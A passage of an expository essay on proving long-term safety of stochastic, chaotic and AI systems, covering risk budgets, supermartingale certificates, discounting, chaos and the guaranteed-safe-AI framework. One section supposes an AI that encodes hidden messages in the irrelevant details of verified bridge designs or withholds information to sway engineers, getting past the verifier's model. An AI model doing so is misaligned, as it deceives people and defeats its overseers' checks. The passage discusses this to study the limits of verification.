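2. Applying this n times gives Pₙ ≤ (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ).
3. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), it follows that Pₙ ≤ e^(−(ε₁ + … + εₙ)).
4. If the sum in the exponent grows without limit, Pₙ shrinks to zero.

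The steps don't have to be independent, because line 1 uses only the floor.

A system can be certain to fail eventually even if every step is safer than the last. Suppose the risk at step k is 1/(k + 1), which gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. By the millionth step, the risk is only about one in a million. But the chance of surviving n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1), which equals 1/(n + 1) and tends to zero.

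Even when failure is certain eventually, it may take a very long time. If the risk at step k is 0.01/k, the risks still sum to infinity, but the chance of failure takes more than 10²⁹ steps to reach 50%. At one step a second, that is over a trillion times the age of the universe. For a machine with a limited working life, the sum over that life matters more than whether the infinite sum diverges.

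If the risks have a finite sum and none of them is 100%, the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever. Shen and his co-authors give the example of independent risks of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The chance of surviving them all is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%. They add that a system can also reduce all later risks to zero by entering a region verified as safe.

Suppose the boat above the weir is in the calm reach, and its crew has a 90% chance of making the jetty, where the boat can stay moored for good. If they miss it, they drop anchor in the gorge, where the anchor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dragging each hour. The anchor will probably hold for weeks, but it is certain to drag eventually. It therefore adds nothing to the crew's chance of staying safe forever, which is exactly 90%.

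Many systems have a positive chance of staying safe forever, from some starting state, if and only if their allowed region contains an invariant set, which is a set of states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove this in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* for systems whose allowed region is closed and bounded and whose next state depends continuously on the present state and a random disturbance. The disturbances must be independent, follow the same distribution and have a known limit, and any disturbance within that limit must be possible, at least approximately. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) had reached a similar conclusion for systems with a controller.

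This makes the unbounded question easier to answer. Wu and his co-authors first compute an invariant set, which requires knowing the limits of the disturbances but not their probabilities. They then use random samples of the disturbances to bound the chance that the system reaches the set safely within a fixed time. Once the system is in the set, the risk is zero, so the bound holds forever.

The guarantee holds only if the risk at each step is exactly zero, because even a one-in-a-billion risk at every step would make failure certain eventually. For this reason, *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) points out that a bound on a model's one-step error does not in general carry over to an infinite horizon.

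### Spending a budget of risk

A designer may accept a 1% chance of failure over a system's whole life. The simplest way to enforce this limit is to divide the 1% among the steps. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so the total risk is at most 1% if each step's risk stays within its share.

If the total risk is limited to 1%, each of N steps can have an equal share of 1%/N. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) divides one of its risk budgets this way to keep the computation simple, although optimized shares would be less restrictive. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a violation. With equal shares, the constraint on each step becomes stricter as the number of steps grows. Suppose a robot must not touch a wall, and its distance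 from the wall at each step has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

| Steps sharing the 1% | Risk allowed at each step | Distance the robot must aim to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 23 cm |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 43 cm |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 56 cm |

The extra distance is modest, but it depends on the error still following a normal distribution in the one case in 100 million, which engineers can rarely check. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI risk, accounts for inaccurate estimates of such small risks. It divides a total failure probability δ equally among three components of risk and T future steps, then subtracts the possible error in the estimated probabilities, so each estimate must stay below δ/(3T) minus that error. If δ is 1% and the estimates may be off by 1 in 100,000, this limit falls below zero when T exceeds 333,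 and no action can meet the constraint.

If a 1% risk budget were split equally over an unbounded horizon, each step would be allowed zero risk. But the shares can be unequal, because *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) requires only that they add up to no more than the total. For example, step k could be allowed a risk of 0.01 × 2^(−k), which uses half the remaining budget at every step and never exceeds 1% in total. An allowance of 0.01/(k(k + 1)) shrinks more slowly and also adds up to 1%.

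| Step | Risk allowed by halving | Risk allowed by the slower schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 102,400 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 107 billion | 1 in 93,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰³ | 1 in 100 million |

Few real systems could keep to the halving schedule for long. Engineers would need about 320 billion trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk at step 30 is low enough. The slower schedule only delays the problem. If a car's brakes can never be more reliable than one failure in a billion steps, the car exceeds that schedule's allowance after about 3,200 steps. In any schedule with a finite total, the allowed risk must eventually fall below any fixed minimum above zero.

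A system can meet these schedules if the source of danger shrinks quickly enough. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) gives the example of a controller that steers a system towards a target, with noise that shrinks as the system gets closer. Suppose the system starts 1 m from the target, the average squared distance halves at every step, and the forbidden region begins 20 m away. At each step, the chance of being that far away is at most the average squared distance divided by 400. The chance of ever entering the forbidden region is therefore at most (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)/400, or 0.5%. The noise may have no upper limit, so large disturbances are possible at any time before the system reaches the target, but they become unlikely fast enough to keep the total risk small.

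A risk budget also fails if the controller keeps renewing it. Suppose a controller checks at every step that the risk of failure over the next 100 steps is below 1%. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per step always passes, because it comes to 0.995% over 100 steps. But over 100,000 steps, the chance of failure is 99.995%. To limit the total risk, the controller has to count the risk the system has already taken against the budget.

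### Certificates that never rise on average

One can look for a number that measures the danger and does not rise on average, instead of adding up risks. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one, like the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a quantity reduces a claim about a system's whole future to a condition on single steps.

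For safety, the certificate is a function V of the state with three properties. V is never negative, it is at least 1 in every forbidden state, and from every allowed state s,

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s]\le V(s)$$

The chance that the system ever enters a forbidden state is then at most V(s₀), the value of V at the start. This follows from *Ville's inequality*, which *SCARCE* (2026) proves in a few lines. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £1, has no favourable games to play, can't go into debt and stops on reaching £100. The gambler's expected wealth at any deadline is at most £1. If the chance of having reached £100 by then is p, the expected wealth is at least 100p pounds, so p is at most 1%. This is true for every deadline, so the chance of ever reaching £100 is also at most 1%.

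Suppose a robot is working on an endless flat roof, d paces from the edge. With each step it moves one pace away from the edge with probability 2/3, or slips one pace towards it with probability 1/3. Let V = 2^(−d), which is 1 at the edge. Its expected next value is

$$\tfrac23\,2^{-(d+1)}+\tfrac13\,2^{-(d-1)}=2^{-d}$$

so V stays level on average. A robot that starts 10 paces from the edge therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever falling off. It has no invariant set to retreat to, since enough slips in a row would bring it to the edge from anywhere. It is fairly safe because it tends to move further and further away, and its per-step risk dies away as it does so.

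Now suppose there is a wall 20 paces from the edge, and a robot at the wall stays where it is when it tries to move further away. At the wall, V now rises by about 1 in 3 million per step on average, so it is no longer a supermartingale. The risk also no longer dies away, because wherever the robot is, it has at least a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of falling within the next 20 steps, by slipping 20 times in a row. By the divergence result, the robot will eventually fall off. Wu's theorem applies to the walled roof but not to the endless one, which is unbounded.

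Many certificates allow for a small rise like this. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, review conditions under which V may rise on average by up to β per step. In the simplest case, the chance of failure within T steps is at most

$$V(s_0)+\beta T$$

For the robot that starts 10 paces from the edge of the walled roof, the bound is 0.13% for 1,000 steps, 3.3% for 100,000 and 32% for a million. After about three million steps it exceeds 100% and is useless. Refined versions can give tighter bounds for a particular T, but with any positive β they still reach or approach 100% as T grows. Chen and his co-authors explain that researchers turned to finite horizons because most practical systems can't achieve safety over an infinite one.

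Normally distributed noise is a common reason that small risks at each step add up to certain failure. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system with such noise added at every step will eventually leave any bounded safe region with probability one. The normal distribution has no largest value, so from every state in the region, a disturbance could be big enough to push the system out. No certificate can therefore give a useful bound on the chance of failure over all time.

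### A guarantee that turned out to be false

This effect is easy to overlook in continuous time. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended barrier functions to systems with random noise. One of its theorems stated that a system will stay safe forever with probability one if h, the number that is non-negative inside the safe set, never falls on average at a rate greater than h itself. Several later papers relied on this result.

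*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) disproved the theorem with a simple counterexample. The system is Brownian motion, a random jitter with no preferred direction, and the safe set is x ≥ 0, with h = x. Since x doesn't change on average, the condition holds everywhere in the safe set. But the jitter can carry x below zero. If x starts at 1 and the noise has unit strength, the chance that this has happened is 32% by time 1 and 92% by time 100.

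The original proof used induction over time intervals that each ended when h crossed a chosen level. The induction would cover the whole future only if the intervals' lengths added up to infinity. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses it again infinitely often in the next instant. All later intervals therefore have length zero, and the induction never gets past the moment when h first reaches the level.

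Over very short times, noise moves a system more than control does. A steady push moves it a distance proportional to the time t, while noise typically moves it a distance proportional to √t. In a ten-thousandth of a second, a push of 1 m/s moves the system 0.1 mm, while noise of unit strength moves it about 10 mm. So at the edge of the safe set, no push of limited strength can prevent noise from carrying the system out.

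So and his co-authors show that if the noise has strength σ, pushing the system away from the edge at a speed of at least σ²/(2h) keeps it inside with probability one. With σ = 1, that means 50 m/s at 1 cm from the edge and 500 m/s at 1 mm. A push that grows only like 1/√h is not enough, even though it too becomes infinite at the edge. They also give a new proof that an older type of barrier function, which tends to infinity at the edge, guarantees safety with probability one. No real engine can supply an unlimited push, so this guarantee is of limited practical use. But real gusts and bumps have a maximum size, and a designer who can establish it can go back to using an invariant set that allows for the worst of them.

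### Putting the long-term probability into the next step

If some risk is unavoidable, a controller can at least keep the chance of future safety above a chosen level. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, apply the barrier condition to that chance instead of to the state. Let F(x) be the probability that a system in state x stays safe for the next H seconds, and let ε be the risk that the designer will tolerate. At every moment, the controller must choose an action for which

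$$\text{expected rate of change of } F\;\ge\;-\alpha\,\big(F-(1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where α is a positive constant. F may fall while it is well above 1 − ε, but must not fall on average once it gets there. If it starts above 1 − ε and the controller always meets the condition, then at every later time the probability of staying safe for the following H seconds is at least 1 − ε. The certificate is "myopically verifiable" because the controller only has to examine the immediate future.

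The same team's *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) compares this rule with three others that restrict only what happens next. In the simulation, a noisy system must keep x above 1, and each controller takes the riskiest action its rule allows. With ε = 0.1 and H = 10, the average probability of safety stayed close to 0.9 under this rule and fell well below that under the other three.

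A second simulation added a trap: once x falls to 1.5, the controller loses all influence and the system drifts towards the forbidden region. The state x = 1.5 is still allowed but unrecoverable, like the car's position 30 m from the wall. The probability of safety fell to zero under the three other rules but stayed close to 0.8 under the new rule. This is below the intended 0.9, probably because noise sometimes pushes the system into the trap, where no action can meet the condition.

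The guarantee also covers only H seconds at a time. A system that leaves the safe region and comes back counts as safe again in later windows, so different runs can fail in different windows. If ten successive windows each had an independent 90% chance of being safe, about 35% of runs would be safe in all ten.

The main drawback is the computation needed to find F for every relevant state before the system starts. Wang, Jing and their co-authors used 10,000 simulated runs for each estimate. On a grid as fine as the one for the race-track car, with 159 million points, that would take about 1.6 trillion runs. Smaller risks need more runs. Estimating a risk of one in a million to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million runs for each state. The team reduces the work by reusing runs from one controller to evaluate another, and by using equations that link the probabilities of neighbouring states.

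### How discounting hides late disasters

Planners and learning programs often give less weight to later outcomes. They multiply a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. This keeps the total finite over an unbounded horizon, but it also makes distant disasters look cheap. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 1,000,000 counts as follows:

| When the loss happens | Its weight in the plan today |
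| --- | --- |
| now | 1,000,000 |
| in 100 steps | 366,000 |
| in 1,000 steps | 43 |
| in 2,000 steps | 0.002 |

A planner with this discount factor will accept a guaranteed loss of 1,000,000 in 1,000 steps in return for a gain of 50 now. At one step a second, the loss is less than 17 minutes away. Similarly, at a discount rate of 5% a year, eight billion deaths 500 years from now count for about a fifth of one death today.

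Discounting a safety constraint has the same effect. Suppose the discounted probabilities of a first failure must add up to no more than 1%. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per step gives a total of 0.98%, which satisfies the constraint even though the system is certain to fail eventually. Discounting by 0.99 is mathematically equivalent to assuming that the run has a 1% chance of ending at each step, so the constraint only limits the risk for runs that last about 100 steps on average.

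Cordiano and his co-authors avoid this by discounting the operating costs but not the safety constraint. Their constraint sums the undiscounted probabilities that the first violation happens at step 1, step 2 and so on, which gives the exact probability of ever violating the specification. The best action can then depend on how much time has passed, because discounting reduces the weight of later costs relative to later risks. They therefore include in the state the current discount factor and a record of whether a violation has already happened, so that the controller can still choose its action from the present state alone.

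## Does chaos rule out a guarantee?

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow until they change its whole later course. This sensitive dependence limits forecasts even when nothing in the system is random, because nobody can measure its current state exactly. But a safety guarantee does not always need a forecast, and some chaotic systems provably stay within fixed limits forever.

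Suppose two copies of a system start a small distance δ apart. If the system is chaotic, the distance after time t is roughly δe^(λt) for as long as it remains small. The *Lyapunov exponent* λ is the average rate of growth over a long run. If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend the forecast only slowly. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below:

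$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=rx-y-xz,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-bz$$

Here x is the strength and direction of the fluid's circulation, while y and z describe how temperature varies across the layer and with depth. With Lorenz's values (σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3), λ is about 0.906 per unit of time.

| Initial error, compared with the largest tolerable error | How long the forecast lasts |
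| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.6 time units |
| 1 in a million | 15.3 time units |
| 1 in a billion | 22.9 time units |

So measuring a thousand times more precisely always extends the forecast by the same 7.6 time units. Lorenz concluded that nobody could forecast the weather far into the future, but he could not determine how far from his equations. He thought the limit for the real atmosphere might be a few days or a few centuries.

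### Can better data always extend a forecast?

In Lorenz's 1963 equations, a forecaster can predict any future date by measuring the starting conditions precisely enough. In the real atmosphere, some dates may be impossible to forecast however precise the measurements are. Palmer explains that Lorenz argued this in 1969, and that the argument depends on small whirls of air, where errors grow faster than in large weather systems.

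Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and ignore differences within each box. Suppose such a model, given perfect observations, can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes removes some errors, but in Palmer's example those that remain grow twice as fast. The first halving therefore adds only 3.5 days, the next adds 1.75, and so on. Even with infinitely many halvings, the forecast reaches only

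$$7\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots\right)=14\ \text{days}$$

Other meteorologists dispute this picture. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules dominates at such a small scale. In a reply under the same title, Palmer called their model plausible but heuristic, and cited work suggesting that large-scale flows may be sensitive even to the motion of single molecules. The two-week figure is also in question. Shen, Pielke and colleagues, in *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere*, trace it to 1960s estimates that assumed errors double every five days.

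Palmer accepts that nobody has proved or disproved his version of the butterfly effect. Shen agrees in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* (Campbell, 2025), but Pielke told Campbell that a butterfly categorically cannot cause a distant tornado.

Palmer had linked the question to an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. AI agents at OpenAI have since solved that problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite in a finite time (Mint, *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*). The equations can therefore break down for one specially constructed flow, but the proof does not determine how fast errors grow in ordinary weather, so it leaves the fourteen-day limit undecided.

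### Unpredictable but confined

Lorenz noticed that each peak of z in his equations largely determines the next one. He idealized the relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1: double the number if it is below one half, and otherwise double its distance from 1. Starting from 0.2 or from 0.201, the rule gives:

| Step | From 0.2 | From 0.201 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.402 | 0.002 |
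| 3 | 0.4 | 0.392 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.432 | 0.032 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.272 | 0.128 |

The difference doubles at every step, so an error in the ninth decimal place spoils the forecast within about 30 steps. But the rule can't produce a number outside the range 0 to 1, so both columns will always meet the specification "stay between 0 and 1". We can prove this without forecasting the numbers.

The full equations have the same property. Knill, in *The Lorenz System*, gives a short proof using the quantity

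$$V=rx^2+\sigma y^2+\sigma(z-2r)^2$$

If we differentiate V and substitute Lorenz's equations, the terms containing xy and xyz cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-2\sigma\left(rx^2+y^2+b(z-r)^2-br^2\right)$$

1. V can rise or stay level only where the bracket is zero or negative. Those states fill a solid ellipsoid, D.
2. Since D is bounded and includes its surface, V has a largest value c on it. Choose a number C slightly above c, and let E be all the states with V ≤ C. E is a larger ellipsoid that contains D.
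3. Everywhere on the surface of E, V is falling, so the system is moving inwards. A system that starts inside E therefore never leaves.

E is an invariant set, and C − V is a barrier function for it. With Lorenz's values, c is about 33,451. If C = 33,600 and the system starts in E, x stays between −35 and 35 forever, although no practical measurement of the starting state would let us predict even the sign of x after 100 time units. The proof works because friction and heat loss outweigh the heating once the motion is strong enough. Lorenz showed that the same holds for a class of systems with friction and a steady supply of energy.

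This guarantee is useful only if the forbidden states lie outside the ellipsoid. Suppose the specification requires that the fluid never reverse its direction of circulation, so x may not change sign. In the solution Lorenz computed, x changes sign repeatedly at irregular intervals. Someone would have to control the fluid to guarantee that it meets this specification.

### Control without a long forecast

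A controller can often make up for chaos by correcting the system before errors have had time to grow. Suppose x is an unwanted deviation that grows at the rate λx, disturbances add at most W to that rate, and the controller can subtract at most U. In the worst case the controller can stop the deviation from growing only if λ|x| + W ≤ U, which means

$$|x|\le\frac{U-W}{\lambda}$$

If λ = 0.9, W = 1.1 and U = 2, the controller can keep any deviation x of up to 1 from ever growing beyond 1. If errors grow ten times as fast, the limit falls to 0.1, but the guarantee still holds indefinitely. The controller only has to measure the present deviation accurately enough to push in the right direction before x reaches the limit, so it doesn't need to predict anything.

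In this example the controller must be stronger than the disturbances. For some chaotic systems, a method called *partial control* works with a controller that is weaker than the disturbances. Suppose a number must stay between 0 and 6. At each step it triples if it is 3 or less, and otherwise becomes three times its distance from 6. Left alone, 2.5 becomes 7.5, which is out of range. Now suppose that after each step a disturbance shifts the number by up to 3, and a controller can then shift it by up to 2.

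The controller can keep the number in range forever by always moving it to 1 or 5, whichever is nearer. Both become 3 at the next step. The disturbance then leaves the number somewhere between 0 and 6, where every point is within 2 of either 1 or 5. Nobody can predict which one the controller will use next, because that depends on the disturbance.

The controller has this advantage because it acts after seeing the disturbance and has more than one acceptable target. The boat's crew above the weir had to choose an action before they knew what the current would do, and this controller would fail if it had to do the same. The example also has no margin for error. If each correction misses its target by up to 0.1, the next step triples that error to as much as 0.3, and the method can cope only with disturbances of up to 2.7.

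For real systems, the safe states are harder to find. *Finding safety in partially controllable chaotic systems* (Sabuco, Zambrano and colleagues, 2012) introduced the Sculpting Algorithm. It works backwards from the forbidden states, as in the boat example, but lets the controller act after the disturbance.

*Partially controlling transient chaos in the Lorenz equations* (Capeáns, Sabuco and colleagues, 2016) applied the algorithm with r = 20 instead of 28. At that value the fluid moves chaotically for a while and then settles into a steady rotation, which the study treated as the outcome to avoid. (In some ecosystem models, the end of chaos means a species dies out.) The computation started with a grid of about 64 million states and excluded a ball of radius 4 around each of the two steady rotations. The controller acted every 1.2 time units. In between, disturbances could shift the state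 by up to 1.5, but corrections of at most 1.0 kept the simulated system away from both steady rotations.

If the controller is weaker than a certain minimum, the algorithm removes every state. For the Hénon map, another standard example of chaos, Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán (2018), in *Partial control of chaos*, found that the controller must be able to make corrections as large as 0.18 to handle disturbances of up to 0.3. They also point out that rigorously proving that the algorithm converges would be extremely difficult, because the chaotic saddle, the set of states underlying the chaotic motion, has such a complex shape. Using a grid adds a further error, which the 2016 paper estimates could require about 5% more control in the worst case. These results are good numerical evidence that a weak controller can be enough, but they are not a proof like the one for Lorenz's ellipsoid.

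### The chaos objection to verified AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers prove an AI system is safe relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. The paper considers the objection that the world is too complex and chaotic for anyone to build an accurate enough model, even in principle.

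Their main answer is to include the uncertainty in the model, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is sound, but it weakens as n grows, as any guarantee with a constant per-step risk does. It also requires knowing ε, and for a chaotic system, the model's estimate of its own error can be badly wrong.

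For example, Palmer describes a 2023 weather forecasting experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial errors in forecasts a thousand times smaller. The errors grew rapidly in physics-based models, as theory predicts, but not in an AI model. Anyone who used the AI model to estimate the limits of forecasting would have been far too optimistic. According to *AI meets its match* (Sidik, 2023), this fault made little difference to everyday forecasts at the time because measurement errors were still much larger. But it would have mattered for a guarantee that relied on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

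For people and other systems that are hard to predict, Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for every one of them. Chaos is then no obstacle, because the proof holds whichever of those behaviours occurs. The set is hard to choose, because the proof doesn't cover anything left out of it, but hardly any action passes if it includes everything people could physically do. The designers of RSS ran into the second problem with motorway driving, where they could exclude extreme behaviour by assuming a maximum braking rate. It is much less clear what the equivalent assumption would be for how a million people might act on a chatbot's advice.

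Dalrymple and his co-authors also argue that many of the most worrying scenarios require a predictable world, because they involve an AI that carries out complicated plans with high reliability. If the world is predictable enough for that, they reason, people can build an accurate enough model of it. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) supports part of this argument. It rejects stories in which a superintelligence makes someone speak in a slightly different tone to start a long chain of events that ends in human extinction. Chaos, it argues, would make some link in the chain unpredictable.

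This argument works against plans that an AI would have to fix in advance, but an AI that watches the results and adjusts doesn't need a long forecast, just as a controller doesn't. AI Impacts itself notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds if they adjust the inputs every day, and that a pinball player can do better by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board. A plan also needs only one route to success, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. Some disasters take hardly any prediction to cause; for example, someone who releases a contagious virus doesn't have to know who will catch it.

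Finally, they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them true, and a method with a weaker guarantee may need weaker assumptions.

Chaos alone does not rule out a guarantee. A ship's captain cannot know where a storm will be in two weeks, but she can stay safe indefinitely using only the current forecast if she always stays within 10 hours' sailing of a safe harbour, gets at least 24 hours' warning of any storm, and heads for harbour at every warning. She then has at least 14 hours to spare. This guarantee depends on a limit to how suddenly a storm can arrive. If a storm can form overhead in six hours, she has no guarantee, even if forecasters can predict every other storm a month ahead. For an AI system that acts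 among people, a similar limit on how suddenly danger can arise is likely to be the hardest condition to establish.

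## What if the model of the world leaves something out?

Suppose the boat crew's chart shows the lake and the river but omits the weir. The backward computation starts from the forbidden states, but this chart has none, so the computation removes nothing and every course counts as safe. The computation is correct, yet a crew that relies on it can go over the weir. Every safety proof has this weakness because it applies only to a model of the world.

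### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of AI systems to write this model down and let others inspect it. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, combines the world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails. For the car and the wall, the model is the equations for speed and distance, the specification forbids touching the wall, and the verifier checks the induction over stopping distances.

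The framework allows for models of very different quality. A neural network that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom, a model that experts have audited ranks higher, and a model that provably follows from the laws of physics ranks higher still. For surroundings as complicated as an economy, people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand, so AI would have to help write it.

Their definition also requires the model to be complete, meaning that it should include every potential future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate those effects. An over-approximation allows for more than can really happen, so a proof that covers all of it also covers what actually happens. Suppose an engineer knows only that a car's brakes slow it by between 4 and 6 m/s every second. A proof that assumes 4 allows 50 m for the car to stop from 20 m/s. If the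 true figure is 5, the car stops in 40 m and the extra 10 m does no harm. On ice, where the true figure might be 1, the car would need 200 m, so the proof would not guarantee that it stops in time.

Widening the ranges in a model protects against wrong values for the quantities it includes, but not against quantities it omits. Dalrymple and his co-authors note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. A model that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it omits these flips.

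One remedy is to extend the proofs to the hardware, using processors and sensors that provably meet their specifications and reveal tampering. This would close many gaps, but a proof about a chip's design applies only to chips that match the design, and someone has to inspect the chips to confirm that they do.

### How model error grows with time

Dalrymple and his co-authors give a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ for a model with a chance ε of error at each of n steps, but only for a finite horizon. Over an unbounded horizon, the bound falls to zero and the proof no longer guarantees anything. Disaster is still not certain, because a wrong prediction may do no harm.

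Model error does not always grow like this. Suppose the chart has a 1% chance of omitting a weir but is otherwise exact. A course that stays safe forever on the chart then has at least a 99% chance of staying safe forever on the water, because sailing for longer doesn't change whether the weir is there. If the river also shifts its bed every spring, each year brings a new chance of error, and the bound shrinks again. A guarantee with no time limit therefore needs a model of things that don't change, or that change only in ways the model allows for. Such a model is hard to build for powerful AI, which Dalrymple and his co-authors expect to create unprecedented situations.

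They suggest monitoring the AI while it runs and switching to a backup system if the model's predictions start to fail. This works if the first sign of trouble comes while the backup can still help. A crew that notices an unexpected current on the lake can turn round, but it may be too late if they first notice it in the calm reach.

They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Shorter periods make the proof easier, but the AI must end each period in a state from which the safe mode works. The chance that the model leaves out something fatal also adds up across periods, as small risks do across steps.

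### Harm through channels outside the model

People are the hardest thing to include in the model. Suppose an AI designs bridges, and a verifier proves that each design will carry its load. The model covers steel and wind but not the engineers who read the drawings. If thousands of designs are equally sound, the AI could pick ones whose irrelevant details encode a message, and the proof would still be correct. The AI could also influence the engineers by leaving information out.

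Developers could try to train the AI to avoid needless complexity and to choose without bias among equally simple designs. That would probably make hidden messages harder to send, but it would not rule them out, because a very capable system might influence people with hardly any extra complexity.

Forbidding all influence on people would go too far, since it would also forbid good teaching. Nobody has yet written a specification that separates the influences people would welcome from those they wouldn't. An AI that had to satisfy every plausible version of such a specification might do nothing.

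The framework looks more promising for narrow tasks. A robot could install solar panels under a specification that forbids injuring animals or permanently altering buildings and limits what it says to people to a fixed script. This avoids most of the problem of modelling minds, but a general-purpose chatbot can't work from a fixed script.

### The British programme

The largest test of these ideas has been *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to check other AI agents. ARIA hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

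ARIA originally intended to give £18 million to a non-profit for the machine-learning part of the plan. Late in 2025, according to its 2026 update, it moved away from that part and expanded the work on mathematical tools for writing models and checking proofs. Nora Ammann, who wrote the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, also took over from Dalrymple as programme leader.

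ARIA says the core mission, a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, is unchanged, but it expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Those fields suit the method because programs and circuits have exact written designs, so much of the world model already exists, although Rowhammer shows that even these models can be incomplete.

### Keeping several models at once

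A system that doesn't know which model of the world is right can consider many. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one of the models is correct but nobody knows which. The cautious course is then to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm under each model and act on the highest estimate.

The method gives each theory a weight, which rises when the theory predicts the observations well. A theory stays on the committee if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories with more weight. If the true theory starts with weight w and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the committee forever. While it stays, the highest risk estimate on the committee is at least as high as the true risk. The proof applies Ville's inequality to the inverse of the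 true theory's weight, which is a supermartingale.

The chance δ covers the whole future, so this kind of model error doesn't compound. The risks of the actions themselves still do.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start. A theory that nobody included has a weight of zero, which no amount of data can raise. But including more theories can leave the true one with a smaller starting weight, which requires a lower α. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, α must be below 1 in 100,000, so theories with very little support can block an action.

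Bengio and his co-authors tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. They simulated 10,000 runs of up to 25 pulls each. With a small α, the system rejected almost every pull, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, the system rejected few pulls and the machine often exploded. Bengio and his co-authors don't resolve how to limit the excess caution, but they suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

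### Traps

An agent that has to learn the model by acting can also fall into a trap, an action whose irreversible harm it can discover only by taking it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can't safely try either action, and if it ignores one, it may be giving up the high reward.

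Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. A common version is *ergodicity*, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. Another approach is to judge the agent only by how well it does from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell does perfectly, because no action there is better than any other.

### Exploring only where return is possible

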